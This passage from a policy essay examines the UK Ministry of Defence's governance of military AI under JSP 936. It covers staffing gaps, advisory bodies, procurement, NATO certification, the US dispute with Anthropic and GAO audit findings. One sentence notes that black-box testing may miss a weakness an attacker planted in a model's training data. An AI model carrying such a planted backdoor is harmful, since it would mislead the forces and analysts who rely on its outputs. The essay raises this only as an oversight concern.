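The biggest problem, raised in every statement, was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff. Some technical experts were helping their RAISO on top of their main jobs. The shortage weakens the approval route, because an official with no expert to consult cannot easily challenge a team's claim that analysts will catch 90% of mistakes. The ministry also acknowledges that it still has to turn its general policy into guidance for specific uses and that senior staff need more training.

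The review concludes that the level of governance matches that of AI activity, and that organisations manage ethical risk appropriately for the risks they hold. But both conclusions rest on what the organisations reported about themselves. The review does not disclose how many AI systems the ministry has, how many received each rating, how many projects were refused or halted, or how many incidents occurred. It ends by urging the ministry to act on "the report's recommendations", but does not list any.

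### Scrutiny from outside

The AI Ethics Advisory Panel gave outsiders some access. It met ten times between 2021 and October 2025, commented on draft policies and examined real cases. It could only advise. It reportedly met for the last time in December 2025, and its replacement, the AI Expert Advisory Group, had reportedly not met by November 2026.

If those reports are right, the ministry went almost a year without this kind of advice while building the first parts of the Digital Targeting Web. The gap also came at a bad time for JSP 936. The ministry had promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026, and commenting on draft policy was one of the old panel's most useful jobs.

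*Killing By Code*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, contains what the group believes to be the first published list of British military AI programmes. The list includes Project Asgard, which is meant to help the Army find and strike targets, and a "virtual assistant" for the crew of a future combat aircraft. The group reports that the ministry refused to give details. A list of names does not show a system's risk rating or who approved it, but without one, members of Parliament would not know which systems to ask about.

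The ministry also keeps no central record of which policy documents staff wrote with AI, and it leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produced. In November 2026, Thomas (2026) reported these results of a freedom of information request in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*.

This is consistent with JSP 936's exemption for low-risk office tools. The ministry has also followed the directive's rule on labelling AI-made material in two of its publications. The foreword to JSP 936 discloses that AI helped to produce it, and *Laying the Groundwork* discloses that staff used AI for spell checks and summaries.

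A label is enough for someone reading one document, but an organisation that has to correct many also needs a register. If a language model turned out to have been misquoting the law of war for three months, a register would let the ministry find every affected policy in an afternoon. Otherwise, somebody would have to check documents for labels one at a time, and would miss any that the author forgot to label. The ministry should register policies on matters such as detention or the use of force, but it does not need to register every email.

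### Bought and allied systems

Companies supply much of the ministry's AI. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, lists reliance on private contractors, secrecy and weak safeguards among the reasons for concern about human control.

The Ministry of Defence says some suppliers take an "exceptionally conscientious approach" and consider law, ethics and safety from the start, but others are less capable. Defence organisations reported a pressing need for more consistent contract terms, and some do not know enough about AI to judge what they are buying. The ministry suggests adding supplier questionnaires and model cards to the purchasing process, and encourages RAISOs to work with commercial staff on better contract terms.

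The contract largely determines what the ministry can find out later. If it does not entitle the brigade to error rates for each type of vehicle, the supplier can refuse to provide them after the first mistaken flag. If three organisations buy the same software under separate contracts, they may get different levels of access and each pay for the same tests.

Before Britain uses AI from abroad, the RAISO must also have a statement of ethical assurance for it. The rule is weaker when Britain shares or exports its own AI: the RAISO only "should" be satisfied, and only "as far as possible", that the other country will use it in line with British policy. Britain can refuse to use a foreign system, but it has much less control over what a buyer does. It could at least make the permitted uses a condition of sale, because a recogniser built to help analysts on farmland could end up choosing targets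 in a foreign city.

The UK Ministry of Defence's rules on sharing AI cover its outputs as well as the software. Allies would have to agree beforehand on how to label these outputs and what testing they require, because an artillery unit that receives the coordinates of a "confirmed" launcher has no time to ask who or what confirmed it.

Some information about a model may remain hidden whatever the contract allows. The US Air Force has reported that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news summary of an official audit. Britain, a smaller customer, is unlikely to get more access to the same models.

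A buyer can still test a closed model by giving it realistic inputs and counting the mistakes. This can establish an error rate, but it will probably not find a weakness that an attacker planted in the training data. The results also apply only to the version tested, so the ministry should insist that suppliers do not change a model without warning. POST adds that dependence on international technology companies can undermine national autonomy and create a security risk. A British unit that relies on a foreign model could lose access to it because of a dispute that does not involve Britain.

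### NATO's work on certification

Certification could give buyers some assurance about systems they cannot inspect. An independent assessor would examine the software under a duty of confidentiality, and each ally could rely on the certificate instead of repeating the assessment. The UK Ministry of Defence reported in JSP 936 (November 2024) that NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, with British support.

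The value of a certificate depends on what the assessor examined. A certificate for a company's procedures can show that the company keeps records and trains its staff, but not that its software can distinguish a water tanker from a fuel truck. A product certificate should specify the version, test conditions and error rates. Otherwise, an ally might treat a certificate based on tests in Norwegian snow as proof that the software works in a desert.

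In October 2026, the Conservative MP Stuart Anderson asked how Britain was cooperating with other countries to regulate military AI. In its reply (Anderson and Kumaran, 2026, *Armed Conflict*), the government mentioned a United Nations resolution it had co-sponsored, an international process on responsible military AI, and work with allies on NATO's general approach, but not certification. Without a usable standard, a RAISO has to rely mainly on assurances from the ally or the supplier.

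### The United States in 2026

The United States has kept the ethical principles it adopted in 2020 but changed the policy around them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the US Government Accountability Office (2026), which audits the government for Congress, still describes "Responsible AI" as the Department of Defense's way of putting the principles into practice. In January 2026, the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, issued a strategy that put speed first. Under the strategy, Responsible AI requires using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

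A supplier's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its product. The AI company Anthropic's contract prohibited the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) relays the appeal court's account of what followed. On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

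The government also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That court called the government's supporting record "slim" and set the designation aside in August. In September, an appeal court, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold a separate decision made under a 2018 procurement law (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national-security risk.

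In October, Anthropic asked the full appeal court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court probably would.

The government's supporters have a serious argument about reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for operations. A commander should not discover mid-mission that the software's terms forbid the next step. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to set defence policy.

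Anthropic's main reply, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), is that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. A buyer can avoid the uncertainty that worries Thayer by choosing another supplier, but the judges have disagreed on whether it may also label the first supplier a security risk.

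The 2020 principles contain neither of Anthropic's prohibitions. They require appropriate human judgement and the ability to switch a system off, but they do not forbid autonomous weapons. Anthropic's contract was therefore stricter than the department's principles. If suppliers may no longer set such limits, only the law and the department's own rules remain, and more depends on how well the department enforces them.

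GAO's audit found that enforcement was weak. In August 2025, the department moved its chief AI office, which oversees Responsible AI, so that it no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary but to the under secretary for research and engineering. Several other findings, most of them summarised by Bot Mutiny, point the same way:

- The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter.
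- In February 2026, only three of the AI office's ten authorised Responsible AI posts were filled, a figure also reported by Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.
- In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 implementation plan were incomplete.
- The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where some of the riskiest work is likely to take place.

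GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said their project had no requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies or started to. These ten projects cannot represent all 378 that the department reported, but they show that a project can go ahead without anyone having translated the principles into requirements. The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage.

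Britain has published no such failures, but that does not show that it oversees military AI better than the United States does. The American figures are public because Congress asked an outside auditor to collect them. Parliament could ask the National Audit Office to do the same.

The dispute with Anthropic also matters for British risk ratings. A team that buys an American model might count the supplier's ban on certain uses as a safeguard and lower its estimate of residual risk. That safeguard is weak because a new contract can remove the ban. Britain should write its limits into its own orders and, where possible, build them into the software.

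### Whether the principles are public relations

Critics suspect that the British principles mainly serve to reassure the public. Drone Wars UK told Computer Weekly that the UK Ministry of Defence's claims about AI weapons were "vague to the point of meaninglessness", and that nobody could know how the policy would work in practice. The ministry's concern for appearances gives the critics some support. In JSP 936, the ministry tells staff that defence must be "seen to be ethical" and requires them to consult the AI policy team before communicating publicly about ethically sensitive work.

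Wanting to look ethical is compatible with being ethical, and the same passage requires staff to produce evidence and share as much of it as security allows. The principles have also had effects that publicity alone would not need. Organisations have appointed senior officers, rewritten internal policies and trained staff. According to the ministry's review, the directive helped companies understand what is required of them. The ATRACT team used the principles to assess its medical drone and recommended fixed limits to prevent its use for other purposes.

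However, most of this evidence comes from the ministry and concerns procedures. ATRACT is a university prototype, not a weapon in service. The ministry's review names no military project that was refused, delayed or redesigned because of the principles. The published record is consistent both with the principles quietly improving many projects and with teams completing the forms and carrying on as before.

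The number of refusals alone would not show whether the principles bind, because a good process might lead teams to fix or abandon bad designs before anyone had to refuse them. More useful figures would be how many projects changed their design after an assessment, how often somebody outside the team raised a risk rating, and how many systems the ministry halted. For example, if outsiders had raised the ratings of 9 projects out of 60, that would be good evidence that the ratings were more than a formality, whereas the critics would have a much stronger case if outsiders had never raised one.

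The directive is compulsory, with named officers and a route to ministers, so on present evidence "public relations" is too harsh a label. But it binds staff only as far as their superiors enforce it, and people outside the ministry cannot see whether they do. Publishing totals for each rating would not show an enemy how to defeat a particular system. The second permanent secretary, who receives the annual statements and decides on the riskiest projects, is well placed to collect and publish these totals.
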